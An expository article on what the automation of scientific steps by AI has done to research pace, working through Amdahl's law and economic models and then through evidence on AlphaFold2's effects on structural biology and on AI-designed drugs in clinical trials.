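# Lessons from AI-Driven Automation of Other Sciences for AI Research

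## What happens when one step of research is automated

AI-driven automation of science is the use of trained models, sometimes together with robots, to do parts of research that scientists used to do. It is now used in biology, chemistry, materials science, weather forecasting and mathematics. Output rose quickly in some fields once a step was automated, but in others the work was held up by a slower step, such as a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial. Companies that build AI now also use it in their own research, including alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend and to check that they do. The other sciences provide evidence of how automating one step affects the pace of research as a whole.

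### The steps of research

Most research projects go through some version of five steps: choosing a question, proposing candidate answers (such as a molecule or a proof strategy), testing them, checking that the result is true and new, and putting it to use. Projects often return to earlier steps. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery With AI-Aided Automation*, Schneider, Altintas and Atkins depict research as a loop of using a model of the world to choose an experiment, then using the data to revise the model. In their view, the need for a person at some point in the loop has limited its speed.

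AI has taken over different parts of this in different fields:

- Proteins: AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, which laboratories could take months or years to measure.
- Drugs: models propose molecules that may bind to a target protein and rank them for testing.
- Chemistry: in self-driving laboratories, software chooses each experiment, robots carry it out and the result informs the next choice.
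- Materials: models predict which of millions of possible crystals would be stable, so that chemists know which ones to try to make.
- Weather: trained models compute forecasts that meteorologists used to get only from physical simulations on supercomputers.
- Mathematics: AI systems find proofs, and a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can verify them.

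### Amdahl's law

The usual way to work out how much one faster step speeds up a whole project comes from computer design. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, argued against relying on many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions that production computers executed were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. Amdahl (1967) thought designers might halve this share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so extra processors could make computers at most five to seven times faster overall.

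Amdahl's paper has no equations. Saylor Academy, an online course provider, teaches the argument as a formula that is now standard:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here p is the share of the total time that the step took before the improvement, s is how many times faster the step becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes.

When one step of a project becomes 100 times faster, the overall speed-up depends on the share of the project's time, p, that the step used to take. If the step took 30 weeks of a 100-week project (p = 0.3), it now takes 0.3 weeks and the project takes 70.3, a speed-up of about 1.4. If it took 90 weeks (p = 0.9), the project now takes 10.9 weeks, a speed-up of about 9. Improving the step further hardly helps, because the remaining work is now the bottleneck, the part that limits the pace of the whole project. Even if the step took no time, the speed-up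 could not exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 1.43 in the first case and 10 in the second.

### What the law leaves out

The formula is exact only if the job stays the same and every other step keeps its old length. Research often breaks both conditions.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, challenged the law's assumption that the size of the job is fixed. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories had run three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, which under Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to roughly 110 to 200. They reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 because they had used the extra processors to run much larger simulations, while the sequential part stayed about the same size. Scientists do something similar when a step becomes easier, asking for a million predictions where they used to ask for ten.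 But Gustafson's result depends on the sequential part staying small as the job grows. In much of science, that part grows too, because each extra candidate needs its own test.

Better candidates can also save time by reducing the number of tests needed. Suppose one candidate in 100 passes its test, so a laboratory runs 100 tests on average for each success. If a model raises the rate to one in 20, the laboratory needs only 20. Nearly all the time saved is in testing, even though AI improved only the proposal of candidates and each test takes as long as before. A naive use of Amdahl's law would miss this saving because it would treat testing time as unchanged. The gain is limited because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. In a field where one test in ten already succeeds, better candidates can reduce the number of tests per success at most tenfold.

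A model can also remove a step entirely. A surrogate model is trained to imitate a slow simulation or measurement using far less time and resources. Scientists who trust it can stop running the original, but that trust may not be warranted. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens porous materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) recount in *AI in Science* that critics doubted the materials it picked could bind the gas properly, and that one of the scientists replied that the team had never set out to identify new materials conclusively.

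Laboratories can run tests side by side. A hundred month-long tests take more than eight years if run one after another, but only a month if a laboratory has the equipment to run them all at once.

Reorganizing research around an automated step probably takes the longest to produce gains. Factory owners who first bought electric motors put them where the steam engine had stood and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the factory floor. Agrawal and colleagues take this comparison from the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, who think that science is still mostly at the early stage, using AI to replace older tools without reorganizing the work.

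### Ranking candidates when tests are costly

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) try to capture these effects by modeling discovery as a search through combinations. With N possible ingredients, each either in or out, there are 2^N combinations, usually far too many to test. A predictive model, which may be an AI system or a scientist's theory or intuition, assigns each combination a probability q of passing its test. If a success is worth 1 and each test costs c, the best policy is to test combinations in descending order of q, stopping at the first success or once q falls below c.

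An invented example shows the effect of a sharper ranking. Suppose each test costs 0.05. Researchers use intuition to pick ten candidates but can't rank them, so each has a 10% chance of success if the ones before it have failed. Testing them in turn finds a success 65% of the time and takes 6.5 tests on average. Then an AI model spreads the same total probability unevenly, giving four of the candidates 50%, 30%, 10% and 5%, and the other six less than 1% each. Only those four are now worth testing, and the search succeeds 70% of the time and takes 2.2 tests on average.

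In this example, the number of candidates worth testing fell from ten to four. It can also rise, because with a better model the expected value of testing may exceed its cost for more candidates. So even in this simple setting, AI can raise or lower the demand for laboratory work.

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. Within a single search, a more accurate ranking of candidates partly substitutes for tests. Across a whole field, however, Agrawal and colleagues treat prediction and testing as complements: better predictions raise the return on each laboratory, and much of the gain from AI may not materialize unless someone funds more testing capacity. Which relation dominates is an empirical question. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that AlphaFold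 has so far complemented the laboratory measurement of protein shapes more than it has replaced it.

The length of a test also affects whether a laboratory should run tests in sequence or in parallel. Quick tests are better run in sequence, since the laboratory can stop at the first success. When each test takes years, that would take too long, so the laboratory does better to run a batch in parallel, even though some of the tests will turn out to have been unnecessary. Agrawal and colleagues find that slow parallel testing and fast sequential testing can each be a stable arrangement. A field may get stuck in the slow one even where the fast one would be better for society, because switching means changing several parts of the system together. Fast sequential testing also means that each result can improve the model before the next test, an advantage that self-driving laboratories try to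 exploit.

The model makes two assumptions that are not safe in practice. The first is that the AI's ranking is better than the one it replaces. The second, made only in the basic version, is that passing a test is conclusive, but a molecule can bind its target in a dish and still fail in patients.

### How much the remaining tasks hold back the whole

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, starts from the research budget and works out how much faster progress becomes when machines take on more tasks or get better at them. The answer depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at each, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole. A number θ captures this last quantity. If r(j) is the output of task j, progress is proportional to

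$$\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}$$

which is a kind of average over all the tasks. With θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and a huge gain on one task pulls the whole up with it. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which the small values dominate. If two equally weighted tasks both start at 1 and one of them improves without limit, the harmonic mean rises only to 2. Amdahl's law is this θ = −1 case.

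In one of Jones's examples, machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive at everything they currently do. Progress then becomes 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law with p = 1/3 gives a speedup of only 1.5, but because the machine tasks now cost nothing, the laboratory moves the freed third of its budget to the remaining tasks, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest depend on equipment such as centrifuges, telescopes and buildings, the total speedup drops to 1.44.

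Automating more of the tasks that people do matters far more than making the machines more productive. Even with infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of these tasks allows at most a fourfold acceleration, while automating 90% allows a 225-fold one. AI has to take over about half of them to achieve a tenfold acceleration, however capable it is. Jones therefore expects large effects in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks are thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

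These results depend heavily on θ = −1, and the evidence for that value is indirect. A 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it negative throughout, with a median of about −1. But that study used variation in the people on a team, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also notes that a computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet understanding in economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. This suggests a strong bottleneck but doesn't give a precise value for θ. With θ = −1/2, the 2.25 in the example above becomes about 3.4. All these figures also describe the first burst of progress, and later gains will be smaller if new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows.

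The two accounts are mostly compatible, although only one has a ceiling like Amdahl's. In their 2026 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues write the productivity of science as a product of four terms, for generating questions, ideas and designs and for testing, so doubling any one term doubles the total. Whether AI has such an effect depends on what it improves. Their term for design is the chance that a test succeeds, and raising that chance multiplies output until the chance reaches one. Producing equally good candidates faster adds almost nothing for a laboratory that already has more than it can test. The accounts do differ on the role of people. Agrawal and colleagues assume, without showing it, that human judgment will stay indispensable for roughly the next ten years, whereas Jones allows the automated share to rise to 100%.

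### What to ask of each case

These models give no forecast for a particular field until someone fills in the numbers, and four questions do most of that work.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has named three conditions under which AI can help with a scientific problem: a space of possibilities too large to search exhaustively, a clear objective, and enough data or a simulator that can produce it. Models that predict protein structure could be trained on structures that laboratories had been depositing in public databases since the 1970s, and few other fields have comparable data.

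*Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: subjective goals, poor inputs, heavy computation and difficult hardware. Subjective goals make results hard to score. The choice between two scientific models, for example, can come down to taste, whereas the error in a forecast of tomorrow's temperature can be measured.

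Fields differ in how long one test takes. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts drugs and computer chips, which need physical tests, with software, where an AI system can repeat the whole cycle from question to test thousands of times without any physical testing.

The share of the work that automation speeds up, p in Amdahl's law, depends on what the researchers ultimately want, because their goal determines which steps remain after the test. Finding a protein's shape may be 90% of the work for a biologist who wants to know the shape, but it is a small part of the work for a company that wants an approved drug. Making that step 100 times faster barely changes when patients can take the drug.

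## Protein structure prediction and what biologists did with it

A protein's function depends largely on its shape. In July 2021 Google DeepMind published predicted shapes for about 365,000 proteins, including almost every human one. A year later the collection covered more than 200 million. Nearly all of these proteins had no measured structure, and any biologist could now download a prediction for free. Because the release was sudden and affected one well-defined step of research, economists have used it to study how the rest of a science changes when AI automates such a step.

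### Why AI could take over this step

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds, and the chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, a team puts the gene into a host organism that produces the protein, then purifies the protein and crystallizes it. The team then fires X-rays at the crystal and works out the positions of the atoms from how the X-rays scatter. This takes months or years and, by Hill and Stein's estimate, costs around $100,000 or more per structure. Most attempts fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, a US program that ran from 2000 to 2017, got fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected as far as a published structure, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*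 (Mohnen and Gans, 2026).

A protein's amino acid sequence largely determines its shape, so a computer could in principle predict one from the other. But even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. Checking 10^13 of them per second would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Programs also had no scoring rule accurate enough to pick the correct shape out of many plausible wrong ones.

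A search space this large meets the first of Hassabis's three conditions for AI to help. Another condition is sufficient data, which came from the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of measured structures. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure there to publish it. The archive now has about 250,000 entries, including roughly 130,000 unique protein structures. Each one pairs a sequence with a measured shape, which is what a model needs to learn from.

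The remaining condition, a clear objective, came with a contest. Every two years since 1994, the organizers of CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) have given entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet released. The main score compares each prediction with the measured structure after laying one over the other as closely as possible:

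$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction that places 70% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2 and all within 4 scores 90, which the assessors treated as equal to an experiment.

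Until 2016, the winning teams' average score rarely passed 40. AlphaFold's first version averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. Entrants could not have seen the answers, so memorization can't explain the result. Validation is slow and expensive in most of biology, but the contest made it almost free for model builders because laboratories had already paid for the measurements.

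### How AlphaFold2 works

AlphaFold2 is a neural network that doesn't search through possible shapes one by one. It looks for evidence in the evolution of related proteins and turns that evidence into geometry:

1. The user supplies an amino acid sequence. Software finds similar proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences, so that each column shows what different species have at the same position. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often makes a matching mutation at the other advantageous. Columns that vary together are therefore a clue that two parts of the chain lie close to each other.
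2. Alongside this alignment, the network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions, which holds its current evidence about how the two are placed. It refines the alignment and the pair table through 48 blocks of computation, passing information between them. The entries have to fit together: if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. So the network updates each pair by looking at the pairs that its two members form with every third position.
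3. Another part of the network turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid body, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves and rotates them over eight rounds. It then feeds the result back in and repeats the whole process, by default three times.
4. For every amino acid the network also outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the distances to its neighbors would match a measurement. Biologists often treat scores above 70 as usable and scores above 90 as very reliable. A separate table estimates the error for each pair of positions. This helps when two halves of a protein are each well predicted but their arrangement is uncertain.

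DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on structures from the Protein Data Bank and on its own most confident predictions for sequences with no measured structure. AlphaFold2 can also take the measured structure of a similar protein as input, but it does nearly as well without one. Earlier methods were reliable mainly for close relatives of proteins whose structures were already known. AlphaFold2 gave biologists usable predictions for proteins without such relatives, although it does worse when it can find few related sequences.

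### What the predictions leave out

Google DeepMind's own retrospective, *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), credits AlphaFold2 with solving the protein structure prediction problem. That is fair if the problem is the one CASP set, predicting a single structure from a sequence, but biologists often want something else.

Many proteins change shape as they work. Thomas Lane, of the German research center DESY, argued that AlphaFold2's main limitation is that it predicts a single structure, while a moving protein has a distribution of them. A protein's shape can also depend on acidity, salt, or whether a drug or another protein is attached, and AlphaFold2's input includes none of these. An experimenter, however, can measure the protein under the conditions that matter.

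AlphaFold2 is also weak at predicting the effects of mutations. Changing one amino acid out of several hundred hardly alters the alignment of related sequences, so the model tends to predict nearly the same shape, even for a mutation that would stop the real protein from folding.

AlphaFold2's predictions can be wrong even where its confidence is very high. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with measured structures, in which about 10% of the amino acids predicted with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. Two crystal structures of the same protein also disagree in places, but only about half as much.

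Later models have filled some of these gaps. In late 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts the structures of complexes of several proteins. In 2023 it released AlphaMissense, which estimates whether a single mutation is likely to cause disease but doesn't predict the altered shape. AlphaFold3, announced in May 2024, models proteins together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. It still could not simulate how proteins change over time or behave inside a cell, according to *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*, a 2024 article in Quanta Magazine. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published BioEmu, which generates a range of shapes for one protein, and an MIT-led group released Boltz-2, which also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds. Most of the data on what biologists did with predictions end in 2024 or early 2025, so they mainly show the effects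 of AlphaFold2.

### Laboratories kept measuring structures

After AlphaFold2's release in July 2021, researchers kept depositing measured protein structures at the same rate as before or slightly faster, which suggests that predictions could not replace measurements. Hill and Stein found this by counting 61,638 structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank from 2017 to early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins. Over 60% of deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* went on publishing work on measured structures at about the same rate.

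Structural biologists used the predictions mostly to help with their own measurements. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by Google DeepMind staff, lists faster structure determination among the main uses. To reconstruct a protein from scattered X-rays, a team needs both the strength of the waves and their phases (where each wave is in its cycle), but detectors record only the strength. Teams usually solve this by molecular replacement, which uses the known structure of a similar protein as a starting guess. Until 2021 this was difficult or impossible if nobody had measured a similar protein, but now a prediction can serve as the guess.

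Hill and Stein compared proteins that had a close relative in the archive, one sharing at least 30% of the sequence, with proteins that had none. Before AlphaFold2, teams used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points more often for proteins with a close relative. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points. When teams used the method and named their starting model, more than half of the structures without a close relative now started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10% of those with a close relative.

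This may not have increased the total number of structures much, because about 87% of the proteins laboratories solved already had a close relative. Predictions made the faster method available mainly for the other 13%. They also help much less with the earlier steps, such as producing and crystallizing the protein. If those steps take most of the time, Amdahl's law implies that speeding up the final step will barely reduce the total time.

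Hill and Stein caution that laboratories may be continuing these experiments past the point where the results are worth the cost, because structural biologists have spent years learning to do them and many have tenure. The steady rate of publication in leading journals is some evidence against this, but it isn't conclusive because the reviewers are often structural biologists too.

Alternatively, researchers may still need the experiments because they can't rely on the predictions. AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, an essay from a professors' association that is highly critical of AI, quotes a survey that supports this, apparently from a later version of Hill and Stein's paper. Asked whether they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation, 29% of structural biologists answered never and 42% usually not. Only 6% answered always or most of the time.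 Structural biologists may be inclined to answer this way because their skill is in experiments.

*AI in Science: Emerging Evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 deposited structures at a 45–49% higher rate, which seems at first to contradict the flat total. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson identified AlphaFold2 users by their citations and matched them to similar researchers who had not cited it. They acknowledge that this cannot establish causation, because laboratories with more money or ambition may be both more productive and quicker to adopt a new tool. The study came from the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy. Google DeepMind supported the work, although the lab states that it kept full control of the methods, analysis and report.

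Even if AlphaFold2 caused the whole difference, it would have raised the field's total output by only about 7%. About 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 belong to papers that cite AlphaFold2, and a 47% increase means that those teams would otherwise have produced roughly a third fewer. A 7% increase is easy to miss in a series that goes up and down every quarter, so the two studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest.

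### Which proteins they chose to measure

Laboratories seem to have shifted only slightly toward the proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts poorly, although focusing on those would have been a sensible response. Hill and Stein looked up AlphaFold2's confidence for every protein whose structure laboratories solved. The average fell by only about one point after the release, while individual proteins typically differ by ten points.

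According to Hill and Stein, Jerry Qian's 2026 working paper *AI in the Lab* does find that, within narrow classes of proteins, researchers turned away from those that AlphaFold2 predicts very well (with confidence scores above 90), especially where few other scientists needed the structure. Both findings can be true. Suppose one class has an average confidence of 90 and another 80, and laboratories split their work evenly between them, so the overall average is 85. If they then choose proteins that average two points lower within each class, but also shift to doing 70% of their work in the first class, the overall average stays at 85. Hill and Stein would see no change in the field as a whole, while Qian would see a drop within each class. This is a possible explanation, but nobody has yet shown that it is correct.

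The sharper disagreement is over unfamiliar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, sorted the proteins in 245,396 Protein Data Bank entries into families whose members share at least 70% of their sequence. They called a new structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same family before the preceding year. The share of new structures that were novel had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold2, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change came mainly from families that AlphaFold2 predicts with confidence and from papers that cite AlphaFold2. Those papers covered 38% more novel proteins than other papers did.

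Mohnen and Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same archive. They followed about 530,000 proteins and compared those that AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence along most of the chain with those it predicts poorly. For a protein predicted with high confidence along its whole chain, the release raised structure deposits by 41%. But the increase came from proteins that laboratories had already solved, for which deposits rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the proteins solved for the first time were more often close relatives of solved ones. Researchers deposited more structures showing a protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule, and fewer showing a new kind of fold.

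The results probably differ because of the methods, since the underlying data are much the same. Sun and colleagues compare the whole field with a straight line drawn through its past, so anything else that changed around 2021 could affect their result, and they acknowledge that laboratories reopening after the pandemic may have played a part. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, which will miss any effect that reached both. The two teams also count differently. Sun and colleagues treat everything a team deposits on one day as a single project, so twenty structures of one protein with twenty different molecules attached count the same as a single new protein. They measure a share that stopped falling, while Mohnen and Gans measure whether first structures became more frequent.

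The link between citing AlphaFold2 and working on novel proteins, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also find, doesn't by itself show that AlphaFold2 led teams to those proteins. A team that has already picked an unfamiliar protein has no related protein with a measured structure to start from, so it is more likely to need AlphaFold2 and cite it. This must explain some of the link, but it doesn't affect the break in the trend for the field as a whole.

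Sun and colleagues also offer a simple model of why a prediction tool might push researchers in either direction. Let z be how far a protein is from what is already known, and h(z) the chance that a project on it succeeds. What matters is the ratio

$$r(z) = \frac{h_{\text{post}}(z)}{h_{\text{pre}}(z)}$$

of that chance with the tool to the chance without it. Suppose the tool raises the chance from 50% to 60% for a familiar protein and from 10% to 30% for an unfamiliar one. Then r is 1.2 for the first and 3 for the second, and researchers have more reason than before to choose the unfamiliar protein. Molecular replacement on its own has the opposite effect, because it helps most where a similar structure already exists.

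The ratio covers only the chance of success. Mohnen and Gans add that a prediction lowers the value of a first measurement, because it already supplies much of what the measurement would show. If a first structure of the unfamiliar protein used to be worth 100 and is now worth 30, a project with a 30% chance of success has an expected value of 9, slightly less than the 10 it had before AlphaFold2. A structure of a familiar protein bound to a new drug keeps its full value, since AlphaFold2 could not predict it. The dispute is therefore about how much of a first structure's value lies in the basic shape, which the prediction already gives. What laboratories measure now also matters for later AI models, which will train on it, but Mohnen and Gans point out that no single laboratory has much reason to consider this.

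### More research on proteins that had no structure

Far more biologists use protein structures than measure them. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, studies how sperm and egg fuse. It had found that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilization, but not how Bouncer recognizes sperm. The team used AlphaFold-Multimer to look for sperm proteins that might bind to two others already known to be essential for fertilization. The search turned up Tmem81, which had no measured structure and no known role in reproduction. According to the prediction, the three sperm proteins form a complex that creates the site where Bouncer attaches.

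This was still only a hypothesis. The team then showed that the three proteins do interact in zebrafish sperm, and that male zebrafish and mice bred without Tmem81 are infertile. The results appeared in *Cell* in 2024. The prediction picked out one protein worth testing from a very large number, but the evidence that animals need it came from the breeding experiments. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill says that the laboratory lacked the expertise to solve the structure it needed and would have had to wait for someone else to do it.

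To find out whether this happened widely, Hill and Stein used a difference-in-differences design, which estimates an event's effect by comparing how two groups change after it when only one of them was affected. They took 546,646 proteins from Swiss-Prot, a database in which trained biologists link each protein to the important papers about it. About 8% of the proteins already had a measured structure in 2021, so AlphaFold2 added little for them. The release affected the other 92%. The outcome they compared was the number of papers on each protein, excluding papers that report a structure.

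Before 2021, biologists published roughly 9 to 18 times as many papers per protein on the solved group as on the unsolved one. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates. In simplified form, the expected number of papers on a protein is

$$\exp(\alpha + \lambda U + \tau P + \kappa\, U P)$$

where U is 1 for an unsolved protein and 0 otherwise, and P is 1 from 2022 onward and 0 before. The effect of interest is κ. When they split each paper evenly among the proteins it covers (the *Cell* paper counts as an eighth of a paper for each of eight proteins), κ came out at 0.201. Since e^0.201 is about 1.22, papers on unsolved proteins rose by 22% relative to papers on solved ones. Other ways of counting gave 16% and 25%, and by 2024 the difference had grown to 35–40%.

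The 22% increase is only relative. The estimate of τ was −0.497, which means that the number of papers per year on solved proteins fell to about 61% of its earlier level, while the number on unsolved proteins fell to about 74%. These drops probably occurred because the curators of Swiss-Prot had not yet caught up with recent papers, since research on proteins did not collapse after 2021. The 22% is therefore reliable only if the curators fell equally far behind for both groups.

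The design also cannot distinguish new research from research that moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones. Suppose biologists would have written 100 papers on each group without AlphaFold2, and its release leads them to write ten of the papers on unsolved proteins instead of solved ones. The counts become 90 for solved proteins and 110 for unsolved ones, so research on unsolved proteins rises 22% relative to research on solved ones, but the total stays the same. Hill and Stein describe their finding as a change in the direction of research.

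There is good evidence that AlphaFold2 caused at least part of the change. Research on solved and unsolved proteins followed similar trends before 2021. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold2 about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, although only about 2% of all the papers cited it. The AlphaFold database left out proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein also compared very small unsolved proteins with and without predictions. Research grew far more on those with predictions. But the sample was so small that the estimate for 2024 ranges from 2 to 200 times, so this test supports the direction of the effect and gives almost no information about its size.

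Sun and colleagues found a similar shift with different data. They used a language model to identify papers that draw on structural information, then calculated the share of these that were about genes whose proteins had no measured structure. That share had been falling before 2021. By 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above its old trend, and 5.2 points higher relative to papers that don't use structural information. The evidence on what structural biologists chose to measure is divided, but two separate sources indicate that the people who use structures turned toward proteins that had lacked them.

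### No detectable rise in early drug work

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, and chemists who know the protein's shape can choose and adjust molecules to fit it. When AlphaFold2 appeared, many people expected it to speed up drug discovery. New medicines could not have reached patients by 2024, but researchers might already have been running more tests of whether small molecules bind to a target protein, which is one of the first laboratory steps. Hill and Stein counted these tests in ChEMBL, a public database with more than 24 million measurements, and made the same comparison between solved and unsolved proteins.

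They estimated an increase of about 2% for the unsolved proteins, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so drug researchers could have shifted as much as basic researchers did without the data showing it. Only about 1% of the proteins had any entry in ChEMBL, and a few popular targets account for most of the measurements.

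Hill and Stein also warn that ChEMBL relies mostly on published papers and patents, while pharmaceutical companies keep many of their binding tests private. A company that had found a promising new target with AlphaFold2 would have good reason to keep it secret for years. The result is best read as showing no visible change in published work during the first three years.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report that papers that built on AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles as other structural biology papers. But the researchers and laboratories that adopted AlphaFold2 did not see a significant increase in clinical citations across their work as a whole. Clinical citations are also weak evidence of new drug targets, since a clinical article may cite a paper for many other reasons.

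If early drug work really hasn't changed, Hill and Stein think it unlikely that this is because structural biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter for medicine. A program at the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of these.

They think it more likely that a structure is not enough to start a drug project. Before paying for binding tests, a company wants evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. For the HIV drug saquinavir, researchers first showed that the virus could not multiply without a certain enzyme. That gave structural biologists a reason to solve the enzyme's structure, which they did in 1989, and chemists then designed molecules to block it. For most of the proteins that received their first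 structure from AlphaFold2, nobody has established a role in disease. Hill told Kellogg Insight that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully change its pace.

If this explanation is right, binding tests should increase later, once biologists know more about the new proteins. There are signs that biologists are learning more about them. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on how proteins relate to disease began to shift toward the unsolved group around 2023, and by 2024 the relative increase was at least 60%.

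## AI-designed drugs and clinical trials

A molecule that binds to a target protein in a laboratory is still years away from being a medicine. Hill and Stein found no clear rise in published binding tests after AlphaFold2. But drug companies have used other AI models to choose targets and design molecules, and by 2023 they had taken about 75 of the resulting drugs and vaccines into human trials. As of November 18, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

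### From target to approval

A company usually begins with a target, most often a protein that it thinks contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then adjust it until it is potent, reaches the right part of the body and shows no obvious toxicity. The version they decide to develop is called the candidate. The company tests the candidate's safety in animals and then, if regulators agree, in people.

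The figures below for the three trial phases come from the FDA, via AIAIAI.FYI. The range for the earlier work comes from the review *AI in Drug Discovery*.

| Step | Question | Typical time | Share that moves on | Has AI shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, candidate and animal tests | Is there a molecule worth trying in people? | 3 to 6 years | Varies | Yes |
| Phase I (20 to 100 people) | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% | No, but more drugs may pass |
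| Phase II (up to several hundred patients) | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | No clear evidence |
| Phase III (300 to 3,000 patients) | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | No clear evidence |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 6 to 10 months | Most | No clear evidence |

On these figures, only 6 or 7% of the drugs that enter Phase I get through Phase III. Estimates vary, and industry counts often put the Phase III success rate above 50%. Programs also take longer than the phases themselves, because companies need time between trials to analyze results, raise money and recruit patients. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for cancer drugs to go through all three phases, and a less than 5% chance of passing them.

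The clearest time savings from AI come before the first human trial. Insilico Medicine uses AI both to find drug targets and to design molecules. Its *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate, against an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. Insilico supplied both figures, and the comparison doesn't adjust for how hard the projects were.

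### How often AI-discovered drugs pass

The first systematic count appeared in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy that works for drug companies. They examined the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found success rates of 80–90% in Phase I, well above the historical average, and about 40% in Phase II, which is about normal.

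These percentages are based on very few drugs. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney disease research, gives the counts as 21 successes out of 24 in Phase I and 4 out of 10 in Phase II. With such small samples, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 96% for Phase I and from about 17% to 69% for Phase II. The true Phase II rate could therefore be anywhere from half the usual rate to nearly twice it. The definition of an AI-discovered drug was also broad, and included old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use and drugs that acted on a target AI had picked.

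The size of the AI drugs' Phase I advantage depends on which historical success rate they are compared with. Reviews put that rate between 40% and 65%. The FDA's figure is 70%, which is within the confidence interval for the AI drugs.

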